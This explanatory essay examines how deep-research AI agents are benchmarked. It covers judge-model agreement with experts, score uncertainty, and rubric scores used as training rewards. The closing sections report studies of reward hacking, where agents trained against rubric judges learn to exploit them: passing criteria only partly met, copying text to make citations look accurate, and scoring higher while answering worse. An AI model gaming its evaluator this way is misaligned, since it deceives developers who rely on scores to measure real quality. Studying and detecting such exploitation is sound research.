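In 2025, nine of eleven models scored lower with RetroSearch than on the live web, and the average score fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The models ranked similarly in both settings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking fell the most, from 0.48 to 0.39, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.45 to 0.46. Each model attempted each task only twice in each setting, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

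A frozen web can make a task harder or easier. If the collection lacks a page with key information, every agent that needs it will fail, including one that tries an approach the evaluators didn't foresee. If it lacks misleading pages, agents have fewer chances to go wrong. Bosse and colleagues consider the lack of misleading pages especially important, because it is easier to predict the route to the right answer than the many routes to wrong ones. They also couldn't connect commercial research products to RetroSearch, so they tested those on the live web and left out the quarter of tasks that require blocking a page with the answer.

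A newer model may have been trained on information about events after the benchmark's web pages were saved. That information could help it answer one question but lead it to give a later figure than the reference answer on another. Bosse and colleagues therefore expect to collect new pages and rerun the whole benchmark periodically.

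## How closely do model grades match expert judgement?

*Mind2Web 2* reports that its judge model gets 99% of verdicts right. Wang and colleagues, who built *RubricAtlas* from Chinese financial reports, found that a person agreed with one of their judge models on 74% of verdicts and with the other on 72%. The two studies differed in what the judges had to decide, how the researchers chose the verdicts and how they treated disagreements.

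### Checks on research answers

*Mind2Web 2* sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each from different agents, leaving out answers that had failed completely. One evaluator, who had not worked on the judging programs but knew the tasks well from labelling agents' mistakes, then repeated 720 of the yes-or-no checks by hand. The evaluator and the judge model agreed on 685 of the 720, or 95%.

A developer then reviewed the 35 disagreements with the evaluator. They attributed 27 to evaluator mistakes and didn't count one more against the judge because the answer cited two pages that gave different years. The other seven were the judge's errors: three wrong decisions and four cases where the information was in a collapsed section of the web page. Seven errors in 720 gives the reported 99%.

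Nobody re-examined the 685 verdicts on which the evaluator and the judge agreed, so this method can't find mistakes that both of them made. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared mistake in the sample, because the evaluator was wrong about 4% of the time and the judge about 1%. We would expect more if both tended to misjudge the same confusing answers.

The 27 disagreements blamed on the evaluator are a bigger source of doubt. The developer had experience building these judging programs and presumably knew which verdicts came from them, though people do make mistakes over hundreds of tedious checks. A third person who saw both verdicts without knowing their source would have been more convincing. The judge's accuracy is probably somewhere between 95% and 99%, which is a wide range for a benchmark with 34 checks per task. A perfect answer would keep its full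 mark 71% of the time if the judge wrongly failed 1% of the checks it should pass, but only 17% of the time if the judge wrongly failed 5%.

*RubricAtlas* compared its two model judges with one person, the paper's first author, a finance graduate student who had also helped design the method. The student graded 300 criteria without seeing the judges' verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.49 with one judge and 0.43 with the other. Kappa between the two judges was 0.71 across 81,469 decisions, so they seem to agree with each other far more than with a person.

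But Wang and colleagues oversampled difficult cases, choosing 100 criteria that both judges had passed, 100 that both had failed, and 100 on which the judges disagreed. The judges therefore agreed on 67% of the sample, compared with 85% of all decisions. On each disputed criterion, the student had to match exactly one judge, so the student's average agreement with the two judges on those 100 criteria had to be 50%.

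In the published totals, the student matched both judges on 169 of the 200 criteria where the judges agreed. On the 100 where the judges disagreed, it matched the first judge 54 times and the second 46 times. If each group were weighted by its share of all the decisions, the student's agreement with the judges would average about 80%, for a kappa of about 0.6. That kappa is still below 0.71, but the gap is about half as large as it first appeared.

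The student also rejected the judges' shared verdict on 31 of those 200 criteria, or about one in six. Some of these disagreements may have arisen because the student read every passage that either judge had selected, while each judge read only its own selection.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same numbers for answers to Chinese legal questions, graded against criteria written by legal experts. Three experts independently scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the judge model gave the same verdict as an expert on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. The tasks involved no web research, and the criteria were written so that a grader could decide each one from the answer alone.

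Agreement between graders can depend as much on the kind of criterion as on who does the grading. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with no human graders, grade reports by three research agents on the 931 criteria of ResearcherBench. The two models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, but on 14–15% of those that asked for lists or depth.

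Wang and colleagues' judges agreed much less about flaws in arguments than about whether a report contained a required piece of analysis, for which kappa was 0.71. The median kappa for the ten kinds of flaw was 0.16, and the highest was 0.29, for calculations that a reader can't check. Many of the checks in *Mind2Web 2* are narrower than either of these judgements, such as whether a page shows a certain price, so its figure of 95–99% probably wouldn't apply to a rubric about the quality of reasoning.

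### How often do experts agree with each other?

If two experts disagree about a criterion, a judge model can't agree with both. The best evidence on how often experts disagree comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that uses criteria written by physicians to grade a model's replies in medical conversations. These replies are usually much shorter than research reports, and grading them doesn't require opening sources, so HealthBench's figures on disagreement are only a rough guide to web research.

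In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 general criteria, which cover matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Each case was one criterion applied to one reply, usually judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

This agreement is weaker than it may sound. The physicians passed 77% of cases, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. This is lower than the kappas for judges and people in finance and law, though the criteria are too different for a fair comparison.

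Criteria written for a particular case may be easier to agree on. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Sharma and colleagues report that the judge models in *ResearchRubrics*, whose criteria are also task-specific, were at least 12 to 17 points behind the best agreement between people. The judges' macro-F1 was 0.72 to 0.76, so the best figure for people would be just under 0.9.

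On the general HealthBench criteria, judge models agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. HealthBench reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of the replies and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the newer Gemma 4 31B on the full set and got 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against their colleagues. On the 52 conversations that *JHealthBench-L* shares with the HealthBench data, however, English-language judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728.

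A judge model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although people often call agreement between experts a ceiling. Suppose every case had a right verdict, and each physician found it 87% of the time, independently of the others. Two physicians would then agree on about 77% of cases, which is close to the real figure. A judge that was always right would match a physician on 87% of cases, while one that matched on 77% would be wrong 13% of the time, as often as a physician.

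The calculation assumes there is a right verdict, but there may not be one when physicians disagree about how cautious a reply should be. In those cases, a judge that matches physicians better than they match each other may just be better at predicting the majority view.

A fairer test is to treat the model judge as one more expert. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has three senior physicians grade the same 159 answers. It scores each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician settles any criterion on which those two disagree. The judge passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A drawback of the second condition is that a smaller sample makes it easier to meet, because the interval is wider.

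### Why do experts disagree?

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few unusually strict physicians caused the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

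This large remainder could include real differences of opinion and careless mistakes. To separate them, the evaluators would need to have the same physician grade the same reply again some weeks later.

Most of the factors that might have predicted disagreement between physicians did not. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other, and the benchmark's labels for topic and type of criterion explained almost none of the remaining variation. Value-laden wording in a criterion had a small effect. Physicians agreed more about clearly good or bad replies than about borderline ones, but this is partly true by definition, because a reply's quality was measured by the share of physicians who passed it.

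When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when it had no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds didn't change. Even the first effect explained only about 3% of the variation, so better wording won't remove most disagreements. Still, the result suggests that evaluators should make a question specific before they worry about whether its topic is too contentious. For example, a question about ChatGPT's paying users should specify the date and subscription tier.

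### Why agreement between judges isn't agreement with people

Two judge models can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. An evaluator who compares judges only with each other can't tell which, because the agreement statistics are the same in either case.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same answers. Three people and five judge models graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of graders.

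| What they graded | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer invented anything | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether it met the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two measures, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% and 66% as well as two people did. This suggests that the judges were consistent about something people didn't value as much, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they could replace people. The gap was much smaller for the checkable requirements, where the figure was 88%. Adding judges to a panel brought its scores closer to the judges' shared view, but not to the human one.

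Mukherjee and colleagues also warn that the common practice of comparing model judges with the average of several people's grades can make the judges look better than they are. Averaging removes some individual quirks, so the average is easier to match than any one person's grades. On the checkable requirements, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when the judges were compared with the average of all three people. That is higher than the 0.47 between two people, but only the judges were compared with an average. For a fair comparison, the researchers compared both the judges and one person with the average of the other two people. The judges matched that average slightly less well than the person did.

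Judge models may be weaker in some of these languages than in English, but English texts show a similar pattern. For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch collected seven sets of texts that people had graded on scales, and on all seven the judges agreed more with each other than with the human grades. These are weighted kappas for three of the sets.

| Texts | Judges with each other | Judges with the human grades | One person with the others |
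|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Whole conversations with a chatbot | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to general questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

On the essays, the judges in the table agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. Perplexity's Decider, which isn't in the table, graded the essays in two ways, and in one of them it was about as accurate as the people. On the other two sets, the judges in the table matched the human grades better than one person matched the rest. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because they were compared with the average of all the human graders, while each person was compared with the average of the others. So judges that agree with each other more than with people aren't necessarily worse than a human grader, since people may be inconsistent on those texts.

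Some of the gap may also come from differences in instructions. The judges read rubrics written by Rao and Callison-Burch, while the people followed each dataset's original guidelines. On six of the seven sets, every ordinary judge model gave lower grades on average than the people did. That could happen if the people followed unwritten conventions, such as not penalising small mistakes by language learners.

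### Can disagreement between judges help fix a rubric?

Disagreement between judges might still help an evaluator find unclear criteria. If so, a developer could improve a rubric without paying experts, by rewriting the criteria the judges disagree on. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five judges from three companies and three existing sets of human grades.

They first split each rubric into small parts and had the judges grade some practice answers. Then an editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the parts the judges disagreed on most, up to half of the parts in any rubric. They gave the editor the answers the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human grades. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other parts chosen at random. The judges then graded new answers with each version of the rubrics.

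The clearest results were for news summaries that three experts had graded. Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders. They measured agreement with the experts using Kendall's tau.

| Rubric for news summaries | Judges with each other | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Disputed parts rewritten | 0.65 | 0.49 |
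| Other parts rewritten | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Rewriting the disputed parts made the judges agree more with each other but no more with the experts. The version with the lowest agreement between judges had the highest agreement with experts, though that difference is small enough to be chance. On HealthBench replies, rewriting the disputed criteria didn't improve agreement between judges, and their agreement with physicians fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. The third set, of chatbot conversations, showed no clear change.

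This is probably because an unclear phrase has several possible meanings, and the editor doesn't know which one the experts meant. Suppose a criterion requires a "recent" subscriber figure, and some judges accept last year's number while others don't. If the editor defines "recent" as the past twelve months, the judges will agree. But if the experts meant the past three months, every judge will pass answers that the experts would fail. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear phrases, then asking people or consulting the original instructions to decide what the phrases should mean.

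Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, so a unanimous panel is not always right. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main experiment, two judges marked it as met for a reply that consisted entirely of questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so after correctly explaining that the reply broke the rule. Turning the criterion into a penalty for asking unnecessary questions might avoid the double negative that caused the error.

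### How the wording of a criterion changes agreement

Including short examples in a rubric helps a little. Sharma and colleagues added a few to each criterion in *ResearchRubrics*, such as the name of a study or policy that would count, and agreement between the model judge and people rose by 1 to 4 points.

Having a model rewrite and expand the criteria did far more harm, lowering agreement by 15 to 22 points. With yes-or-no grading, macro-F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above the roughly 0.50 expected from random verdicts. Sharma and colleagues think the added detail changed what the criteria meant. If so, the judge may have graded correctly against the new criteria and still disagreed with the people, who used the original ones.

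Han and Kim also had their editor model rewrite whole rubrics, but told it not to add new requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. New content seems riskier than new phrasing, although the two studies used different tasks and editor models.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed what a judge model read when grading school essays and answers to written instructions, while keeping the human grades fixed. Extra context and a few representative examples generally raised agreement with people, while more complicated rubrics tended to lower it. Simpler prompts didn't reliably help. Judges also agreed with people more where people agreed with each other.

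The same rubric edit can raise one model's agreement with people and lower another's. For one essay question, Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 grade five qualities separately, including organisation and word choice, then gave them context and three sample essays. GPT-4o's average agreement with people across the five qualities rose from a tau of 0.45 to 0.54. Llama 3.1's fell from 0.54 to 0.52, and the drop was statistically significant for three of the five. An evaluator who improves a rubric for one judge therefore needs to retest it after switching to another.

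Instead of rewriting a criterion that judges can't grade consistently, an evaluator can drop it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can grade each criterion and remove those with low estimates. A simple version of such an estimate is:

estimated consistency = (times the judges agreed + 1) / (times compared + 2)

If the judges agreed on all three answers for one criterion in a small test, the estimate is 4/5, or 0.80. If they agreed on 57 of 60 for another, it is 58/62, or 0.94. The first criterion has higher raw agreement but a lower estimate, because three answers are too few to be confident. Requiring the judges to be unanimous would be stricter and would reject the second criterion over three disagreements. The method needs enough judges to work well.

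Han and Kim report that this filtering raised agreement with human grades on a separate benchmark, so consistency between judges can be a useful signal, though it doesn't prove accuracy. But filtering could also remove the criteria that matter most. In the ResearcherBench test, the two judges disagreed about twice as often on critical analysis as on lists. A filter applied there would tend to keep criteria such as whether a report names five companies and drop criteria such as whether it compares them sensibly. The judges would agree more, but the score would be a worse measure of research quality. It would be safer to have people grade the inconsistent criteria, if there aren't too many.

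### From single criteria to the whole report

These figures all concern single verdicts or grades, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether an expert would prefer the report with the higher score. A judge can apply every criterion exactly as an expert would and still rank reports differently from the expert, because the rubric may leave out something the expert cares about or give it the wrong weight.

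In the legal test, the judge's ranking of the six models correlated with the experts' rankings at an average tau of 0.80, but the experts had scored the answers with the same rubric. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as a lawyer would. It can't show that the rubric rewards the better legal advice, because any point missing from the rubric affects neither ranking.

The essay data used by Huynh and colleagues include grades from two mismatched schemes. One group gave each essay an overall grade and was told to ignore spelling and punctuation. A later project graded the same essays on separate qualities, including spelling and punctuation. An essay with good arguments and bad spelling could therefore do well under the first scheme and worse under the second, even if every grader followed the instructions.

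Agreement also depends on how the criteria are combined. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights, but it can't rank two essays if each is better on a different quality. They found that cautious rules like this tended to lower agreement.

Two benchmarks came closer to testing overall preferences. *DeepResearch Bench* found 71% agreement with experts on pairs of whole reports, where guessing would get 50%. *DailyReport* also found high agreement with users on whole reports, but those users had already seen the subtask results.

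A judge's mistakes on individual criteria can partly cancel out in the total score. Suppose a judge and an expert disagree on 5 of a report's 25 equally weighted criteria. Their total scores differ by 4 points out of 100 if the judge is too lenient on three and too strict on two, but by 20 points if it is too lenient on all five.

In real disagreements between judges, the same judge is often the more lenient one. Wang and colleagues' first judge passed 56% of criteria and the second passed 48%. They disagreed on about 15% of criteria, and the first judge passed the criterion in roughly three-quarters of those cases. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma 4 was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation but stricter on the general ones, so adding the same number of points to every score wouldn't correct for the difference.

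In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same case also differed, by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1, even though they agreed on about three-quarters of criteria. With about 12 equally weighted criteria per case, and disagreements equally likely to go either way, the average difference would be about half that. Some of the excess probably comes from the benchmark's unequal weights and penalties, and some may come from one physician grading a particular case more strictly than the other.

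Evaluators could test a research rubric by having several experts rank a set of reports before they see any criteria. They could then hold out one expert at a time and check whether the rubric's ranking agrees with the other experts' rankings as well as the held-out expert's does. If the experts consistently prefer a report that the rubric scores lower, their reasons would show which criteria to add or which weights to change.

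## What does a difference between two scores show?

Wang and colleagues had two judge models grade the same financial research reports for *RubricAtlas*. The second judge's scores were 8 points lower on average, out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, got 59.5 from the first judge and 50.6 from the second. But the judges ranked the ten agents in nearly the same order, disagreeing on the order of only three of the 45 pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.87). Of the 36 pairs that the first judge scored more than a point apart, the second reversed only one.

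*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Subtracting one agent's score from another's removes any bias that affects both equally. In *RubricAtlas*, every agent scored lower with the second judge than with the first. The drop ranged from 6.3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 9.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so most of it was common to all the agents. A score of 59.5 therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it, but the ranking of the agents is more dependable.

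However, both judges graded the same reports on the same tasks, so their agreement can't show whether the order would hold on other tasks. When Wang and colleagues resampled the tasks, the 95% interval for tau ran from 0.56 to 0.96.

### How much could be chance?

Four things can change an agent's score even if the agent and the scoring rule stay the same.

| What varies | How to measure it | Example |
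|---|---|---|
| The choice of tasks | Resample the tasks and recalculate the average | Claude's 59.5 in *RubricAtlas* has a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points |
| The agent's run | Run the agent again on the same tasks | OpenAI Deep Research completed 28% of *Mind2Web 2* tasks per attempt, but 40% at least once in three attempts |
| The judge's run | Grade the same reports again | A single report's score in *RubricAtlas* varies by about 4.1 points |
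| The web | Compare the live web with saved pages | o3 averaged 0.51 on the live web and 0.46 on saved pages in Deep Research Bench |

The choice of tasks usually matters most for a single agent's average. Suppose an agent's scores on 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, because some tasks are much harder than others. The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move with a different set of tasks, is:

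standard error = 20 / √100 = 2 points

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so an agent with an average of 60 could plausibly score from 56 to 64 on other tasks of the same kind.

If two such agents attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Giving both the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a hard task lowers both scores. If agent A scores 80, 60 and 40 on three tasks and agent B scores 77, 56 and 38, the tasks differ widely but A's lead is always between 2 and 4 points. When the correlation between two agents' scores across tasks is *r*, the formula is:

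standard error of the difference = 20 × √(2 × (1 − *r*) / 100)

With an *r* of 0.8, this is 1.3 points.

In *RubricAtlas*, Claude leads GLM-5.3 by 2.0 points under the first judge. Both attempted the same 98 tasks, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points (±2.7). If they had attempted different tasks, the interval would have been about ±5.9 points. The actual interval includes zero, and excluding zero would take about 180 tasks if the lead stayed at 2.0.

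The intervals for two scores can overlap even when the difference between the scores is clear. In FutureSearch's forecasting benchmark, for example, agents forecast the answers to 2,386 questions, and a lower score is better. FutureSearch's own system scored 0.116 (interval 0.109 to 0.123), and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 (interval 0.113 to 0.128). Comparing the two systems question by question gives a difference of 0.005, which would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests if they were equally good.

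Comparing scores on a long leaderboard requires more caution. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about two "significant" differences.

### Why thousands of criteria aren't thousands of observations

*DRBench Pro* has 44,102 criteria. If they were independent, the score of an agent that met half of them would have a standard error of 50/√44,102, or 0.24 points. But the criteria are grouped into 144 tasks, each with about 306 criteria across ten research directions. An agent that overlooks one direction can fail around 30 criteria for that single reason.

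A standard correction uses the correlation *ρ* between criteria in the same task:

effective number = criteria / (1 + (criteria per task − 1) × *ρ*)

Even a *ρ* of 0.1 reduces the 44,102 criteria to the equivalent of 1,400 independent ones, which raises the standard error to 1.3 points. Writing more criteria for each task would hardly lower the standard error, because the effective number of criteria cannot exceed 144/0.1, or 1,440.

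The benchmark's developers measured the error more directly. They first built 720 tasks and tested three research systems on all of them, then repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks. With 72 tasks, a system's score differed from its score on the full set by an average of 1.5 points. With 144 tasks, the average difference was 0.8 points, and the three systems kept the same order in all 20 samples. These figures slightly understate the uncertainty, because the full set includes the tasks in each sample.

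### Running and grading again

Wang and colleagues had their first judge regrade 100 reports, using slightly different wording for the penalties. From the changes in scores, they estimated that grading a report once gives a score with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. These errors mostly cancel over 98 tasks, so grading error gives an agent's average score a standard deviation of 0.42 points.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The regrading also lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, and adding tasks wouldn't remove such a shift. If an evaluator graded one agent in March and another in June, the shift could look like a difference in quality. Regrading the old reports alongside the new ones avoids this.

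Each agent in *RubricAtlas* ran only once per task. Wang and colleagues caution that their intervals therefore exclude randomness in how agents write reports. This may be too pessimistic, since luck that varies from task to task already widens the spread of the scores they resampled. But with one run per task, they can't tell how much of that spread is luck.

Repeated runs help more when comparing agents than when measuring one. For two agents on the same *n* tasks, with *k* separately graded runs each, the standard error is:

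standard error of the difference = √((*D*² + 2 × (*R*² + *J*²) / *k*) / *n*)

*D* is how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, *R* is the variation between runs, and *J* is the variation between gradings. Suppose these are 7, 8 and 4 points. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 1.4 points. A second run on each task reduces it to 1.1, while adding 100 tasks instead reduces it to 1.0. Adding tasks therefore reduces the error slightly more for the same number of runs, but each new task needs a rubric, which took about 28 hours of work in *ResearchRubrics*, while a second run can use the existing rubrics.

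### The model and its setup

Even a difference too large to be chance may have little to do with the model itself. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its maker's own web search and 47.9% in the benchmark developers' research framework, which searches a saved copy of Wikipedia. That 11.4-point gap is larger than the 9.2 points between the first and third models among those that used their makers' own web search.

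The developers also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in the open-source framework LangChain Open Deep Research on 24 of the tasks. It scored 57.1%, compared with 45.4% in their own framework. But it made about 134 searches per task instead of 10, and its reports averaged 7,130 words instead of 1,437. A buyer would want to know how much of the improvement came from the extra work and what that work cost.

Report length alone can change the ranking. When the developers asked seven models to aim for 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max fell from 49.1% to 43.3% on the same 24 tasks, while GLM 5.2 fell only from 45.2% to 44.3% and took first place. However, GLM followed the target less closely, averaging about 1,500 words to Qwen's 1,200.

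### The ceiling below full marks

Bosse and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a perfect agent would score about 0.8 on Deep Research Bench rather than 1, because some questions are subjective, some reference answers may be wrong, and the models that help with scoring make mistakes. They thought a capable researcher with plenty of time would also reach 0.8. The best agent at the time scored 0.51.

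With an estimated ceiling of 0.8, the best agent's score of 0.51 is 64% of the marks available to it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.27, so the newer agent closed (0.51 − 0.27) / (0.8 − 0.27), or 45%, of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and a capable researcher. But the ceiling is only the evaluators' rough impression. The newer agent would have closed 56% of the gap if the ceiling were 0.7, and 38% if it were 0.9.

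Grading errors also make the differences between agents look smaller. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly passes 5% of those it doesn't. If the answer really meets a share *p* of the criteria, its expected score is:

0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

A perfect answer would score 0.90, and a true gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as 8.5 points. When good agents score close to 0.90, the remaining range may be too small to tell them apart.

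### Scores in late 2026

The best published scores on three open-ended benchmarks look similar.

| Benchmark | Best agent | Score out of 100 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research Bench, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3 | Correct numbers, sources, lists and judgements |
| *DRBench Pro* | Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 | Coverage of linked facts from Wikipedia |
| *RubricAtlas*, first judge | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | Presence of analyses that financial experts usually include |
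| *RubricAtlas*, second judge | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6 | The same |

The scores in the first three rows measure different things, so they can't be read as steady progress from one Claude model to the next. The *DRBench Pro* score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, not the percentage of criteria met. Breadth gives each research direction equal weight, and depth rewards following a chain of related facts. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 came second overall with 51.0%, followed by o3 Deep Research with 49.5%. An expert given the same general research request as the agent might also score well below 100%, because the request doesn't include the list of about 306 facts.

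The same product can get very different percentages on different benchmarks. *DRBench Pro* collects earlier results for OpenAI's o3-based research agent, which scored 85.0 for coverage on LiveResearchBench, 40.0 for information recall on *DeepResearch Bench II* and 23.4 for coverage on Super Research. Perplexity's research agent scored lower than OpenAI's on the first two and higher on the third.

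Rebuilding a benchmark by the same method can also change its scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had built the tasks and criteria for *DRBench Pro*, so the developers had another model, Kimi K2.6, build new tasks and criteria on ten of the same topics. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and three other models' scores fell by 12 to 18 points. Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The original may have favoured Claude a little, though ten tasks are too few to tell.

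To measure progress, an evaluator has to run old and new agents on the same tasks. FutureSearch has expanded Deep Research Bench from 89 tasks to 169 and lists o3 at 0.452, compared with a best score of 0.553. The top four entries are only 0.013 apart. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, which is plausible when many tasks score 0 or 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than that gap. Claude Opus 4.8's results also suggest that small gaps mean little. It scored 0.493 with low reasoning effort, 0.474 with medium and 0.502 with high.

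### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use differences between rubric scores to train agents. How strongly training reinforces or discourages one of a group of answers to the same question depends on its advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) score each answer by the share of criteria it meets and compare four answers at a time. If the answers score 50%, 60%, 60% and 70%, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If they score 59%, 60%, 60% and 61%, the advantages are the same. A tiny difference, which may be only the judge's noise, can therefore have as much influence on training as a large one. Random errors tend to cancel over many updates, but a consistent bias pushes the agent in the same direction each time.

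An agent learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same score. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that when rewards were rare, only about 6.5% of groups provided a useful signal. Partial credit reduces this problem, as do rewards for individual research steps like those in *Dr.Credit*.

A fixed rubric can stop being useful as the agent improves. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the criteria during training. A model first uses web search results to write criteria for each question. At each step, it compares the agent's latest answers, then adds criteria that reward strengths the rubric doesn't cover or penalize bad behavior, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops added criteria on which all the answers score the same and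 keeps those on which they differ most.

Mei and colleagues instead have a model research each question before writing the grading criteria for it. Training on 1,000 questions with criteria from GPT-5 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on *DeepResearch Bench* from 39.4 to 43.0. They also had agents write the rubrics for their own next round of training. This worked for a few rounds, but when the researchers deliberately continued with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. The share of rewards at or near zero or full marks had risen from 5% to 20% one round earlier, which was a warning sign.

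### Do the gains carry over?

Some gains carry over to rubrics the agent didn't train on. Shao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning added 6.4 to 16.0 points on four outside benchmarks whose criteria people had written or checked. In *DeepRubric*, Zhu and colleagues trained an agent to search fixed document collections and then tested it on three outside benchmarks with live web search. Its average score rose from 60.8 to 68.3. Both teams also rewarded good citations and correct formatting, so the gains can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

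But three teams got different results when they tested DR Tulu on *DeepResearch Bench*.

| Tested by | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 39.0 | 45.4 | +6.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 39.0 | 43.4 | +4.4 |
| Mei and colleagues | 39.8 | 35.5 | −4.3 |

Zhu and colleagues seem to have tested an earlier version, since they list 9,700 hours of computing for its training, while Shao and colleagues' final run took 27,000. Mei and colleagues used a simulated search engine for all their agents, which may have suited this agent badly, and they were comparing it with their own method. Whatever the reason, a gain that becomes a loss in another team's setup is weak evidence of a general improvement.

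Score gains can also depend on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used either a weak or a strong judge to train models to answer medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly passed by the training judge that all three models on a separate panel rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was passing a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them.

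A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model, while judges using the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The result also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two models as judges to compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. For medical consultations, one judge picked the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The judges disagreed about science, and both favored the trained model for dialogue and writing. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics*, the gains remained when two other models graded the answers without the rubric, though these judges also had a reference answer.

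*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this problem every 20 training steps by having the training judge and a stronger judge, built on another company's model, grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. A constant difference in strictness, such as 8 points, leaves the gap between their scores unchanged, so a growing gap probably means the agent is learning to exploit the training judge. A steady gap is less informative, because the agent may be exploiting a weakness that both judges share. All the judges in these comparisons are language models, and human readers might not prefer the same answers.
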